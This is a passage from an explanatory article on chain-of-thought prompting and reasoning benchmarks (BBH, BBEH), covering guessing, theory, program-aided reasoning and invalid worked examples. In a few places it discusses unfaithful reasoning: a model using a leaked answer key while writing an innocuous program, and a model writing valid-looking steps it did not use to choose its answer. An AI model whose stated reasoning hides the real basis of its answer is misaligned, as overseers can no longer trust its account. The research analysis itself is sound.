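Suppose a model can solve a share k of the Boolean questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 86.4% corresponds to solving about 73% of the questions, and 79.6% to solving about 59%. Under these simple assumptions, having only two possible answers halves every difference in ability, so a 14-point gap in the share of questions Flan-PaLM could solve appears as a 7-point gap in its score.

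Accuracy can also fall below 50%. The symbol-tuned 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 46.0% when it gave only the answer and 18.0% when it wrote out steps. The score with steps was probably lower because many of the model's chains ended without a readable answer, as on the hyperbaton task.

Besides guessing, a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons when its mistakes cancel out. In a chain of n steps where each step reverses the value it receives, as "not" does, one mistake flips the final value and a second flips it back, so the answer is right whenever the number of mistakes is even. If the model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2. With five steps and a 10% error rate, the model gets the right answer 66% of the time but writes a flawless chain only 59% of the time, so about one right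 answer in nine comes from a chain with mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote an invalid version of the worked example for their experiment, and it reaches the right answer through mistakes that cancel out.

"And" and "or" can also hide a single mistake. In "True or False and False", a model that wrongly decides that "False and False" is True still gets the right answer, since "True or" anything is True. So an experimenter who plants an error in that step learns nothing if the answer stays the same, because it would do so even in a model that followed its written steps perfectly. To test whether a model relies on its written steps in this task, experimenters have to plant errors that change the value of the whole expression.

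In multistep arithmetic, a guess is almost never right, and two mistakes rarely cancel out. A right answer is therefore much better evidence that the model calculated correctly than it is for Boolean expressions, but it doesn't show that the model did the calculation in the written steps.

### Why long expressions should need steps

Writing out steps helps little on BBH's Boolean expressions. This is consistent with the theoretical work that uses Boolean expressions to explain why steps are useful, because that work is about expressions that can be of any length, and BBH's are short.

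In 1987 Samuel Buss proved that evaluating Boolean expressions of arbitrary length is complete for NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. "Complete" means that the task is in NC¹ and is as hard as any other problem there, because a very simple translation can turn each of those problems into evaluating a Boolean expression.

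A transformer has the same number of layers for a short input as for a long one. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing out steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided that the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Circuits for TC⁰ have a constant number of layers, but each gate can take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are True. All of TC⁰ lies within NC¹. If such a transformer could evaluate every Boolean expression in a single pass, it could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists widely believe that they are different, in which case no such transformer can do this.

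Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar limit for arithmetic and showed that a transformer can overcome it by writing out steps. Boolean logic can be rewritten as arithmetic, with 1 for True and 0 for False. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is therefore at least as hard as evaluating Boolean ones. Under the same assumption about the two classes, a transformer of fixed depth can't evaluate arithmetic expressions without writing out steps unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. A transformer of constant size is enough if it can write out the derivation, simplifying one operation at a time.

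Two papers extend this to other problems. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows that with a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that with T steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. An expression with n operators is a circuit with one gate per operator, so n steps are enough to evaluate it. The BBH worked example does something close to this, applying one operator at a time and writing down the result.

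These limits don't apply to expressions of a fixed length because, for any maximum length, a large enough network can answer every question in one pass, if only by storing all the answers. The limits also concern the hardest expressions of each length, so a model could fail on those and still get nearly all typical ones right.

Short expressions can also be evaluated with few layers, because a network can work on many parts at once. The expression "( True and False ) or ( not True ) or ( False and True ) or ( not False )" has seven operators, so a chain that handles them one by one needs seven steps. A network can do it in two rounds. It can first work out all four brackets in parallel, which gives False, False, False and True, and then check whether any of them is True. The number of rounds a network needs depends on how deeply the brackets are nested, and large models have dozens of layers.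 A long row of "not"s is easier still, because the result depends only on whether their number is odd or even.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduces a harder successor to BBH, notes that BBH problems typically need only a few hops of reasoning, because their makers wanted to challenge the models of the time. An answer-only score of 88% is therefore compatible with the theory. If steps make up for a lack of layers, their benefit should appear as expressions become longer and more deeply nested. A later section looks at how a trained model handles such expressions.

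### Letting an interpreter do the evaluation

The model can also leave the evaluation to ordinary software. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex worked examples with short Python programs as solutions and no final answers. Codex then wrote a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter ran it to produce the answer.

Using programs instead of ordinary written steps raised accuracy on object counting from 73.0% to 96.7%. Accuracy also rose on three other BBH tasks: coloured objects (from 86.3% to 95.1%), penguins in a table (79.2% to 93.3%) and date understanding (64.8% to 76.2%). On coloured objects, accuracy with ordinary steps became erratic and fell as the questions listed more objects, while accuracy with programs stayed close to 100%.

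To test where ordinary written steps go wrong, the team also replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with written steps, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined by hand, the model wrote almost the same reasoning for the large numbers as for the small ones but got the calculation wrong.

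Li and colleagues, whose Chain of Code method appeared in the previous section, tested programs on all of BBH, including Boolean expressions. The table shows some of their results for text-davinci-003, in per cent. For the results in the last column, the model wrote the program and then simulated running it, writing out the values of the variables as it went.

| Task | Answer only | Written steps | Program run by Python | Program traced by the model |
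|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 88 | 89 | 100 | 95 |
| Web of lies | 54 | 100 | 97 | 96 |
| Object counting | 30 | 82 | 98 | 57 |
| Word sorting | 51 | 50 | 100 | 54 |
| Dyck languages (closing open brackets) | 6 | 50 | 99 | 1 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0 | 48 | 100 | 0 |

The perfect score on Boolean expressions is weak evidence of the model's grasp of logic. BBH's expressions are already valid Python, which uses the same words and order of operations, so the model only has to copy the question into a program for the interpreter to evaluate.

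The last column is more informative about the model. On Boolean expressions, it got 95% right when it traced the program itself, and 90% when it wrote the program and then gave the result without a trace. On Dyck languages and multistep arithmetic, its traces were almost always wrong, even though Python got nearly every answer right when it ran programs the model had written. Gao and colleagues saw a similar drop on GSM8K, where Codex scored 72.0% with the interpreter but only 23.2% when it executed its own programs, not far above its answer-only score of 19.7%. The benefit of writing the steps as code comes mostly from having something reliable to run them.

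Many BBH tasks can't be written entirely as code, though. When only Python ran the programs, and any that failed to run counted as wrong, the average over all BBH tasks was 48%, compared with 55% for answer-only prompting. The average was 80% on algorithmic tasks but only 18% on language tasks, because Python has no standard function for things like detecting sarcasm. Chain of Code leaves the lines that Python can't run to the model.

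### What the program guarantees

Gao and colleagues describe the interpreter as "correct by construction, given the right program". Something similar holds for faithfulness, because when an interpreter runs the whole program, the answer is whatever the program computes. Experimenters therefore don't need to test whether the answer relies on the program, as they do with steps in ordinary language.

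The guarantee covers only the lines that the interpreter executes. Python skips any plain-English comments in a PAL program, so a comment could misdescribe the calculation completely without affecting the result. Variable names don't affect the result either, but both comments and names help the model write a good program. When the team removed the comments from the worked examples and replaced the variable names with random characters, accuracy on coloured objects and date understanding fell below that of ordinary written steps. Even so, the comments and names are no more certain to be accurate than any other text the model produces.

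Chain of Code has Python run some lines of a program and the model work out the results of others. In a program that counts fruit, Python keeps the running total, so the final count comes from the additions in the code. But the model decides whether a plum counts as a fruit, and the program's record shows that decision without showing how the model reached it. If the program fails altogether, the model gives the final answer itself, and that answer is no longer guaranteed to come from the steps in the code.

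Running a program also doesn't reveal why the model wrote that program and not another. In the first section's example, a leftover line from an answer key determined the model's answer. A model in the same position could write the one-line program "answer = True". The interpreter would run it correctly and the answer would depend entirely on it, but the answer key would not appear in the program. This is easy to catch for Boolean expressions, because a reader can check whether the program contains the expression from the question. It is harder for a word problem, where the model has to choose which quantities to include and how to combine them. The program shows those choices, but not why the model made them.

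## Worked examples with invalid logic

In 2022, researchers began giving models worked examples with invalid reasoning to test whether models learn how to reason from the examples in their prompts. If they do, invalid examples should not help, and might even lower accuracy below what the model gets when it answers without steps. In most of the experiments, accuracy fell much less than that.

### Changing one part of the examples at a time

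In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) worked mainly with a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. They used four tasks: GSM8K, sorting a list of digits, and two tasks also in BBH, date understanding and sports understanding. One sports question asks whether "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. In the worked solution, Murray is a basketball player and being perfect from the line is part of basketball, so the answer is yes.

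The two researchers split each solution into symbols, patterns and text. Symbols are the numbers, dates or names that the solution is about. Patterns are the equations or fixed sentence forms that connect them, and text is everything else. In the table, "placeholders" were stand-ins for symbols, such as Greek letters for numbers. "Unusual symbols" included decimals, invented athletes and dates after the year 3000. "Wrong patterns" were false statements such as "5 + 3 = 7". Scores are in per cent.

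| Task | Answer only | Original steps | Placeholders | Unusual symbols | Wrong patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.1 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 24.4 |
| Date understanding | 31.6 | 45.2 | 37.4 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| Sorting | 46.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Sports understanding | 71.1 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 79.7 | 46.0 |

Most of these changes don't test validity. When the researchers gave a boy 5.5 toys instead of 5, they changed the question to match, so the solution "5.5 + 5 = 10.5" was still correct. Only the last column shows the effect of false steps, which made little difference on three tasks but lowered accuracy on sports understanding to slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

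The false steps for that task named the wrong sport, for example soccer instead of basketball. The answer should be yes only when the athlete's sport matches the activity's, so with a wrong sport the steps no longer support the answer. A wrong sum in a GSM8K example matters less, because the example still shows that the numbers should be added, and the model can already add. This may be why the results differ so much, though Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest only that the wrong sports confused the model about what the task was.

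Removing parts of the worked examples could also lower accuracy more than making them false. When the GSM8K examples contained only equations, the model scored 10.0%, no better than with answer-only prompting.

### Solutions with almost no valid reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote whole solutions by hand, because a single wrong sum would leave most of a solution intact. One of their questions says that Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42 and they ate 35, and asks how many are left. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one works out that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to make 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39. Seven of the eight rewritten arithmetic examples still ended in the right answer.

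The team also tried examples whose steps were valid but shuffled, and examples whose steps had nothing to do with the question. One irrelevant solution to the chocolate question is about a girl called Patricia growing her hair, and has different numbers and a different final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on 800 GSM8K questions.

| Model | Answer only | Valid steps | Invalid steps | Shuffled steps | Irrelevant steps |
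|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 31.0 | 16.2 |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

For the first three models, keeping the steps on topic and in order mattered much more than making them valid. Flan-PaLM did equally well with all four kinds of steps. Its training had already included written solutions to arithmetic problems, so it had little to learn from the examples.

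Wang and colleagues report that invalid examples preserve 80% to 90% of the performance of valid ones. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K the figure is 81%, but this is a share of the whole score, including the 15.4% the model could get without any steps. Valid examples raised the score by 33.1 points and invalid ones by 24.1, so the invalid examples preserved 73% of the gain. For text-davinci-003, they preserved 92% of the gain.

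The loss for text-davinci-002 was also too large to be chance. On 196 of the 800 questions, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer: the valid prompt in 134 cases and the invalid prompt in 62. That difference of 72 questions is about five standard errors. Invalid reasoning in the examples did lower this model's accuracy, but by far less than one would expect if the model had learned arithmetic from the examples.

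### Codex on all the BBH tasks

Critics replied that these two studies covered only a few tasks, and fairly easy ones. The objection about difficulty is weak, since text-davinci-002 failed more than half the GSM8K questions even with valid examples. The critics have a fairer point about the number of tasks, because Wang's team deliberately left out highly regular ones such as BBH's tracking of swapped objects, where every step has the same wording and some of the team's changes would make no sense.

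Schaeffer and colleagues responded by testing every BBH task. They compared answer-only prompts, prompts with three valid worked examples, and prompts with the same three examples rewritten to contain invalid or nonsensical steps but still end in the right answer. They wrote each rewritten example once and didn't adjust it to improve the results. They could afford to test only one model and chose Codex, which had gained the most from written steps in Suzgun's experiments.

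The marking program could read Codex's answers to almost every question with all three kinds of prompt, so unreadable replies don't distort the comparison. Codex's scores with answer-only and valid prompts closely matched those Suzgun's team had published, except on word sorting.

Averaged over all tasks, valid examples gave the highest accuracy, invalid ones came "close behind", and answer-only prompting did worst. The paper shows these averages only in a chart, without figures, so we can say only that the loss from invalid logic was small compared with the gain from including steps at all. The paper's title calls the gains "equivalent", which is stronger than its finding that valid examples did best on average. Results varied widely between tasks, and no kind of prompt was best on all of them.

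Averaging over all of BBH can understate how much invalid examples reduce the gain on tasks where steps matter. For example, valid examples might add 30 points and invalid examples 20 on half the tasks, with neither helping on the rest. The averages would then differ by only 5 points, even though each task that benefits would lose a third of its gain. Codex's gains came mostly from the algorithmic tasks, so the results on those tasks are a better measure of the effect of invalid logic than the overall average.

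### The invalid Boolean example

The example evaluates "not ( ( not not True ) )", which is False. The table shows the expression's actual value after each line of the invalid solution.

| Line of the solution | Is it sound? | True value of the expression |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets come first, then "not", "and" and "or" | Yes | False |
| English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" inside the brackets becomes "not True" | No | True |
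| By the same logic, "not ( ( not True ) )" becomes "not True" | No | False |
| "not True" is False | Yes | False |
| The answer is False | Yes | False |

The solution uses one false rule about English twice. Each use removes a "not", which reverses the value of the expression, so the second use undoes the first reversal. The rest of the solution is sound. It gives the order of operations in the same words as the valid example, shortens the expression one small change at a time, and ends with the right answer in the usual format. A model that learned everything except the false rule would lose very little.

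If Codex had adopted the rule, which reduces any row of "not"s to a single one, it would have gotten the right value when the number of "not"s was odd and the wrong one when it was even. For instance, it would have reduced "not not True or False" to "not True or False", which is False, when the correct value is True. Comparing Codex's accuracy on expressions with odd and even rows of "not"s would therefore show whether it had learned the rule. Schaeffer's team reported accuracy on the task as a whole, which can't show this.

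The two versions of the example differ in layout as well as validity. The valid solution splits the expression into named parts, while the invalid one rewrites the whole expression in sentences. Any difference in accuracy between them could come partly from the layout.

The mistakes in the invalid date understanding example cancel in a similar way. Tomorrow is 11/12/2019, and the question asks for the date one year before today. The solution first concludes that today is 11/12/2018, going back a year when it should go back a day. It then gives the date a year earlier as 11/11/2018, going back a day when it should go back a year. Both steps are wrong, but together they subtract what the question requires. A model could learn from this example to subtract a day and a year, which is most of what the valid example teaches. It could learn much less from the invalid chocolate solution, because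 that solution never adds the two girls' chocolates together.

### Errors in the original prompts

While writing the invalid examples, Schaeffer's team noticed errors in at least three of the original BBH prompts. Suzgun's team confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections.

- In *multistep arithmetic*, one solution correctly reaches −41 × −3, then rewrites it as (−61) × (−3) and gives the result as 123. That is the right answer to the original product, but −61 × −3 is 183.
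- In *navigate*, which asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, someone facing along the positive y-axis takes seven steps to the right. The solution puts them at (0, 7), when they should be at (0, 0).
- In *web of lies*, the solution calls a person "Vine" in one place and "Vina" everywhere else.

Schaeffer and colleagues take these errors as a hint that prompts don't have to be logically correct to work. But the errors are minor. The first looks like a copying mistake, since it appears between the correct numbers and the correct result, and the last is only a misspelled name.

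Another team found an error in the arithmetic prompt. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Google's PaLM 2 wrote out steps for questions from five BBH tasks, and annotators marked the mistakes. Mak explains in *Our Annotations Guide for BIG-Bench Mistake* that the first step in the arithmetic examples was wrong, and that every chain the model wrote for this task began with the same step. The team deleted it before giving the chains to the annotators. The model had clearly copied this flaw from the examples. A step that is the same for every question is easy to copy and may have no effect on the calculation that follows, so copying it may not have reduced the model's accuracy.

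### The steps that the models wrote

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that there is little good evidence that logical reasoning causes the gains from chain-of-thought prompting. Their experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because they varied the logic of the examples and measured only whether Codex's answers were right. They didn't report whether the steps Codex wrote were valid.

Codex may have written valid steps despite the invalid examples. The gain could then come entirely from sound reasoning that the examples prompted but didn't teach. Alternatively, Codex may have written invalid steps and still reached the right answers, either because its mistakes cancelled out or because the answers didn't depend on the steps. The average accuracy could be the same in both cases.

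Wang's team examined the steps text-davinci-002 wrote and could hardly tell the chains produced with invalid examples in the prompt from those produced with valid ones. When the final answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always valid. The team also measured the share of intermediate numbers in the reference solutions that appeared in the model's steps. It was 43.9% with valid examples and 39.8% with invalid ones, a smaller drop than the drop in final-answer accuracy. For text-davinci-003, the share was slightly higher with invalid examples (50.2%) than with valid ones (48.4%).

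Valid and invalid examples also led to similar mistakes. The team examined 20 questions that the model got wrong only with invalid examples and 20 that it got wrong only with valid ones. In each set, a fifth of the mistakes were calculation errors, and most of the rest came from misunderstanding the question or leaving out a step. If the model had learned its logic from the prompt, one would expect invalid examples to produce new kinds of mistakes, such as unexplained numbers.

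Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had already learned to solve such problems in training, and that the examples mainly showed them what form the solution should take. But they add that if someone had wanted the model to imitate the invalid solutions, it would have failed to learn the task, and that a model that ignores what the examples show might also ignore unusual instructions that matter.

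These findings make it more likely that Codex also wrote mostly valid steps on BBH, but they come from other models answering arithmetic and factual questions. They also do not show whether the models relied on the valid steps they wrote, because Wang's team altered only the examples.

### More examples and newer models

Later experiments found that mistakes in worked examples can sometimes harm a model's reasoning. *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with one mistake in every worked example. The mistakes had minimal effect on arithmetic, but the model's whole chain of reasoning often failed on logic problems like Coin Flip. That task asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't turned it over.

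Schaeffer and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether more invalid examples would do more harm. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, the closest study to a replication on newer models. They kept the final answers in the examples correct but falsified the steps. In GSM8K solutions they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division, and in date understanding they moved the dates by 30 days. With four or five examples, accuracy was about the same as with valid ones, as in the earlier studies. With 40 examples, it fell by about half on both tasks. On Coin Flip it stayed fairly stable, unlike in the GPT-3.5 experiment, though the two teams used different models and different kinds of error.

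Three examples per task, as in the BBH prompts, may therefore be too few to override what a model learned in training. Yang and colleagues also found that the models assigned less stable probabilities to their own words when the prompt contained false examples. They suggest that the models had detected the errors, but this is hard to establish from probabilities alone. When the BIG-Bench Mistake team asked PaLM 2 directly to locate the mistake in a chain, it succeeded only 7% to 22% of the time, depending on the task. A model may do well despite bad examples because it makes little use of their logic, without detecting that the logic is bad.

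Stronger models seem to need worked examples less, whether or not their logic is valid. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models on GSM8K and the harder MATH problem set. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step. For the Qwen2.5 models, adding eight valid examples usually made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. Replacing half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", or shuffling all the words, did not significantly lower accuracy in most settings. Older models such as Llama 2 7B still benefited from examples.

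The 2022 results with invalid examples were surprising because those examples preserved most of a large gain in accuracy. But if valid examples don't improve a newer model's accuracy, there is no gain for invalid ones to preserve, and equal scores show only that the model didn't need the examples.

Good examples can even make reasoning models less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five such models, from the Qwen3 series and a series trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When given detailed solutions to related problems, the models were less accurate on difficult mathematics and science questions than they were with no examples.

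Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, offer a way to describe such results. They define an example's usefulness as the model's error rate without it minus its error rate with it. This can be negative even when the example is correct. In the logic puzzles, they added irrelevant facts to the example questions and reordered the premises, but left the written steps and the answers unchanged. In the word problems, they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. Every step in the examples was still valid, but these changes could reduce accuracy substantially, especially for smaller models, on harder tasks, and when more of the examples contained them.

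## Harder tasks and unfamiliar problems

By early 2025 the strongest models scored above 90% on BBH and close to 100% on many of its tasks, so researchers could no longer use it to distinguish between those models. On a task with 250 questions, the gap between 96% and 98% is five questions, which a few mistakes in the answer key could account for.

### Why BBH became too easy

Models had improved, but the questions also had weaknesses. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (BBEH), by Mehran Kazemi and colleagues at Google, points out that 8 of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers. Most questions are short, and some have shortcuts. The geometric shapes task describes a drawing as a list of commands, such as "move to this point" and "draw a line to that one", and asks which shape they produce. A model can answer "triangle" whenever it sees three line commands, without working out where any of the lines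 go. It could still write a valid paragraph about the coordinates before answering, even if it didn't use that reasoning to choose its answer.

The questions also resemble each other. In *General365*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) paired questions with their nearest neighbours in the same benchmark and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro rate how similar the solutions were, from 0 for unrelated reasoning to 5 for essentially identical reasoning. BBH averaged 4.71, with 77.8% of its questions scoring 5, while the team's own puzzles averaged 2.16. BBH has many more questions than *General365*, which makes a close match easier to find, and the judge was a language model. But the result is easy to believe for tasks like Boolean expressions, where every question follows one template.

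### How Google's researchers built a harder set

Kazemi's team replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. Most tasks have 200 questions and one has 120, for a total of 4,520. The team tested drafts on two Google models, one general-purpose and one trained to reason, and kept making each task harder until both scored below 70%. As with the original BBH, the choice of questions therefore depends partly on where particular models did poorly.

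Some of the new tasks are longer or contain more distractions. Others make familiar knowledge less useful. For example, a model could learn the adjective order for the old hyperbaton task from ordinary English text. The new task uses an invented variety of English with its own adjective order, which the model has to infer from examples.

To make the Boolean expressions task harder, the team first lengthened the expressions, but the reasoning model handled them by writing Python. The team then replaced the truth values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", so a model has to decide whether each sentence is true before applying the logic. For example, "not (The capital of Canada is Ottawa) or not (The capital of Canada is Toronto)" becomes "not True or not False", which is True. In the final task, each question gives five expressions, and the model has to pick the one that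 is true.

This task has 200 questions with five options each, so random guessing would score about 20.0%. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o scored 22.5%, which is less than one standard error above guessing. The reasoning models scored higher, with DeepSeek R1 at 55.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini at 67.0%. If the models guessed at random on every question they couldn't solve, the share they could solve is (accuracy − 0.2)/0.8. The scores then suggest that GPT-4o could solve about 3% of the questions, R1 44% and o3-mini 59%.

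The prompt asked models to think step by step, so GPT-4o was close to chance even with written steps. The gap in scores is therefore between models that write ordinary steps and models trained to reason, which write much longer chains. This comparison doesn't test the theory that steps become necessary as expressions grow, because that would also require scores without steps. The new task also mixes logic and factual recall, and the score doesn't show whether a model failed because it applied "not" wrongly or because it misremembered a capital city.

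### The scores of early 2025 and of 2026

The headline results from early 2025 were 9.8 for the best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 44.8 for the best reasoning model, o3-mini. These are harmonic means, which penalise a model heavily for failing any one task. The harmonic mean of n scores is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

One very low score pulls the harmonic mean down much more than the ordinary average. If a model scores 60 on 22 tasks and 1 on the 23rd, its ordinary average is about 57, but its harmonic mean is only about 17. A single zero would leave the formula undefined, so Kazemi's team added 1 to every score first.

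DeepSeek R1 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, compared with 23.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 54.2% for o3-mini. But R1's harmonic mean across tasks was only 6.8, because it scored zero on two tasks and close to zero on a few others.

Later reports often use that simpler measure, so their figures belong beside 54.2 and not 44.8. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists these scores for a family of models whose weights anyone can download:

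| Model | BBEH questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4 |

The Gemma 4 models wrote out a chain of thought before answering, while Gemma 3 had no special mode for doing so. This can't explain the whole improvement, since the smallest Gemma 4 model also wrote one and scored barely higher than Gemma 3. In little more than a year, a 12-billion-parameter model nearly matched the best score of early 2025, and the 31-billion-parameter model beat it by 20 points.

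Gemma 4 is not among the strongest models of 2026. Liu, An and colleagues tested models closer to the frontier and describe both BBH and BBEH as almost saturated. By their measure, BBEH's questions are even more alike than BBH's, with an average similarity of 4.80. The problem extends beyond these two benchmarks. *HyperLogic* (2026) reports that three frontier models differ by at most three points on five of seven existing tests of reasoning in natural language. On its own Chinese logic problems, seven models' scores range from 44.6% to 77.6%.

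### Where training to reason helped most

Kazemi's team compared o3-mini with GPT-4o task by task. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| BBEH task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | 6.5 | 90.0 | +83.5 |
| Temporal sequences (finding meeting times) | 0.0 | 68.5 | +68.5 |
| Object properties (tracking a changing collection) | 0.0 | 56.5 | +56.5 |
| Word sorting | 22.0 | 77.5 | +55.5 |
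| Hyperbaton with invented rules | 7.5 | 32.0 | +24.5 |
| Causal understanding | 54.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0 | 16.0 | −7.0 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 38.5 | 24.0 | −14.5 |

The largest gains came in counting, planning, arithmetic, and data structures and algorithms. Common sense, humour, sarcasm and causal questions gained least. The BBH scores of 2022 divided in much the same way, even though o3-mini was trained extensively to use a chain of thought and the 2022 models were not. The drop in the sarcasm score is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. It may have little to do with written steps, though, because OpenAI designed o3-mini as a small, cheap model, and it may contain less information about how people talk.

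Liu, An and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 both as a chat model and in its reasoning mode, on puzzles that need no more than school-level knowledge. The reasoning mode raised overall accuracy from 37.6% to 54.9%. The gain was largest, almost 26 points, on puzzles that require finding the best strategy, and smallest, about 12 points, on puzzles with misleading information or rules that contradict common sense. Accuracy rose in every category, so the benefit isn't confined to problems with an obvious procedure.

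### What a benchmark score can support

A rise from 54% to 74% on BBEH shows that models got better at reasoning only if BBEH measures reasoning. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies this idea to language models, using BBH scores from a public leaderboard.

An ability isn't directly observable, so psychologists infer it from the pattern of many test results. In the simplest version, a model's score on task j is

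score = aⱼ + bⱼ × ability + error

where aⱼ reflects how easy the task is and bⱼ how strongly it depends on the ability. If several tasks rise and fall together across many models, a shared ability may explain why. The trouble with language models is that nearly all scores rise with the number of parameters. When researchers fit the formula to benchmark results, the "ability" it finds is therefore mostly a stand-in for size.

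Computer scientists have the opposite problem because their scaling laws predict scores from model size but leave out measurement error. The laws therefore fit the quirks of particular benchmarks as if these were real differences in ability. Kearns combines the two approaches by treating size as an influence on a model's abilities, which then produce its scores, with some error. This fitted the BBH results better than the psychologists' formula did, and predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than scaling laws did.

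A single BBH score supports a claim about its own questions, asked in the format used. A claim about logical reasoning in general requires several different tests whose results agree after accounting for model size. Kearns argues that flawed benchmarks can be useful together because their errors tend to average out, but this works only if the errors are independent. If every benchmark uses templates that models can exploit, or has leaked into the training data, averaging more of them won't remove the error they share.

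The same caution applies to standard errors. Testing a model on 250 Boolean expressions gives a quite precise estimate of how well it handles expressions from that template, but not of how it would handle a different kind of question. Two widely discussed papers from 2025 argue that it would often fail.

### Small models and unfamiliar strings

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao and colleagues studied whether chains of thought still work when a problem differs from the training data. This is hard to test on large commercial models because outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on strings of letters.

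The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A. The other moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn LAMP into YNZC and then NZCY. The intermediate string, YNZC, is the chain of thought. The team could change the combination of operations, the string length or the question format, and measure how far each test was from the training data.

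The models got essentially everything right on familiar combinations of operations, but the share of completely correct outputs fell to about zero on new combinations of the same operations. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on shorter and longer ones. A little further training on the new kind of problem restored accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned particular cases and could quickly learn more. Zhao's team concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

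The experiment also produced right answers with the wrong steps. The two operations give the same result in either order. Moving the L to the end first turns LAMP into AMPL, and then replacing the letters gives NZCY again. When models that had learned one order were asked to use the other, some wrote the intermediate string for the order they had learned, then gave the correct answer.

A model trained on only one operation has no information about what another does, so its failure on the other is little evidence about its ability to reason. Failure to combine two familiar operations is stronger evidence. The software engineer Sean Goedecke replied in a 2025 blog post that the models were tiny and the task too mechanical, with no language to reason in and no choice between lines of thought. Zhao's team found the same pattern in models of several sizes, but trained all of them on letter strings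 alone. A large model's training data includes explanations of many thousands of procedures, from which it may have learned something about following a new one.

BBEH allows a rough test of Zhao and colleagues' claims on large models. Its hyperbaton task uses invented adjective orders, which a model can't have memorised. o3-mini got 32% of the questions right, where guessing would get about 1%, but it still failed on two thirds of them. Zhao and colleagues may therefore be right that unfamiliar problems are harder for models, but wrong that success on them is an illusion.

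### Puzzles with more and more moves

The other paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested commercial-scale models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. It used four puzzles that could be made gradually harder without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 take 1,023.

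For two of the models, the team could compare versions with and without a long chain of thought. The versions without one did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the chain of thought helped on moderately hard ones. Both versions failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all puzzles with 5 disks and none with 10.

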